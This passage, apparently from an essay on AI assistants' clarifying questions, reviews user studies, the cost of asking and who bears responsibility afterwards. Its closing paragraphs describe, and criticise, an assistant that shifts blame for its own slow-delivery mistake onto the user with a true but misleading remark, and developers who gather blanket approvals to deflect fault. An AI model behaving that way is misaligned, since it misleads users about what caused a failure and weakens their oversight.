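Zheng and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. People may feel that a topic is settled once they have discussed it, or they may look less closely at a plan that visibly follows their wishes. The experiment can't separate the two, because only the people who answered questions got plans built around their preferences. A third group, whose preferences the assistant already knew and followed without asking, could help. If this group checked their plans as little as the people who answered questions, the plan's fit with their preferences would be the more likely cause.

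Participants didn't have to live in the flat or wait for the lock, so people might check more carefully when a decision is real. But the experiment used errors that were fairly easy to find. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement, but only one found a statement that contradicted the assistant's sources.

Zheng and colleagues propose that an assistant state which requirements it has checked and which parts of a plan rest on assumptions, so that users keep checking the plan themselves. It could also take extra care over the parts it asked about, since users are least likely to catch errors there. For the smart lock, it might write, "You chose to install it yourself. The lock must be working within a week, and delivery takes two." This would show that the lock will arrive too late, so an assistant able to write it should fix the plan first.

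### The costs of asking

A question takes time to read and answer, and it is worth this time only if the answer is likely to prevent something worse. If p is the chance that a guess would be wrong, c the cost of a wrong guess and q the cost of a question, asking saves effort on average when

p × c > q

Suppose a question takes ten seconds to answer and undoing a mistaken change to a meeting time takes a minute. The assistant should then ask if its guess has more than a one-in-six chance of being wrong. If the mistake would be a cancelled flight that takes three hours to sort out, it should ask even when that chance is only one in a thousand. This assumes that the answer tells the assistant what the user wants. An irrelevant question takes the same ten seconds and doesn't reduce the chance of an error.

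Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment didn't find two questions a burden. They rated the extra effort 2.8 out of 7 and the questions' usefulness about 8 out of 10. But the questions were unusually good, because two researchers had picked the best 18 from 54 candidates, and each question had two clear options. The paper cites earlier research in which poor questions made it harder for people to find information. The paper also doesn't count the time people spent answering, so the shorter reviews don't show that asking saved them time overall.

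The 2023 study of GPT-3.5 warns that an agent that constantly clarifies or acknowledges things can be irritating, so it also measured whether models did so at the same points as people. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) penalizes each extra turn when it scores models on their questions. It found that models with high accuracy didn't always ask efficiently or stop at the right time. One way of prompting models helped them work out what the user wanted, while another mainly reduced the number of turns.

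Delay matters more when the user has gone away. If someone leaves an agent with an hour's work and it stops after five minutes to ask a question, they lose most of the hour. Huang and colleagues recommend that agents ask before taking actions that depend on the missing detail, which would let them continue with other work in the meantime. An agent could also ask its questions together at the start, though it may not yet be clear which ones matter.

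### Who is responsible after an answer?

Answering a clarifying question can shift responsibility for the result towards the user. A user who has forgotten the 10 a.m. meeting can hardly prevent the assistant from picking the wrong meeting until it asks, "The 10 a.m. or the 3 p.m.?" If they then choose the 10 a.m. by mistake, the assistant has done what they asked, and most of the fault is theirs.

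This seems fair for the detail that the question settled, but extending it to the rest of the result would be unfair. When the lock arrives after two weeks, an assistant could truthfully say, "You chose to install it yourself." The remark would suggest that the user's choice caused the delay, and a user who remembers choosing might well believe it. The cause was the assistant's choice of a lock with slow delivery.

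None of these studies of clarifying questions varied who took the blame for a failure, so any implications for blame are inferences. Zheng and colleagues explained the planted errors to participants at the end, and could have asked them then whose fault it would have been if the plan had failed. People who had helped to shape a plan might accept more responsibility for it. But they might also expect more from an assistant that had asked about installation, and blame it more for overlooking the delivery date. Given people's tendency to blame failures on others, the second reaction is at least as plausible.

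Developers could exploit the shift by having an assistant ask for approval of everything, so that there is always a "yes" to point to. The experiment gives a reason to give such approval little weight. Participants who later said they had noticed an error had accepted the faulty paragraph in 24% of cases, and in those cases they arguably shared responsibility for it. Participants who said they hadn't noticed anything had accepted it in 92% of cases. Their "yes" mostly meant that they had missed the problem, so it would be unfair to tell them afterwards that they had agreed to it.
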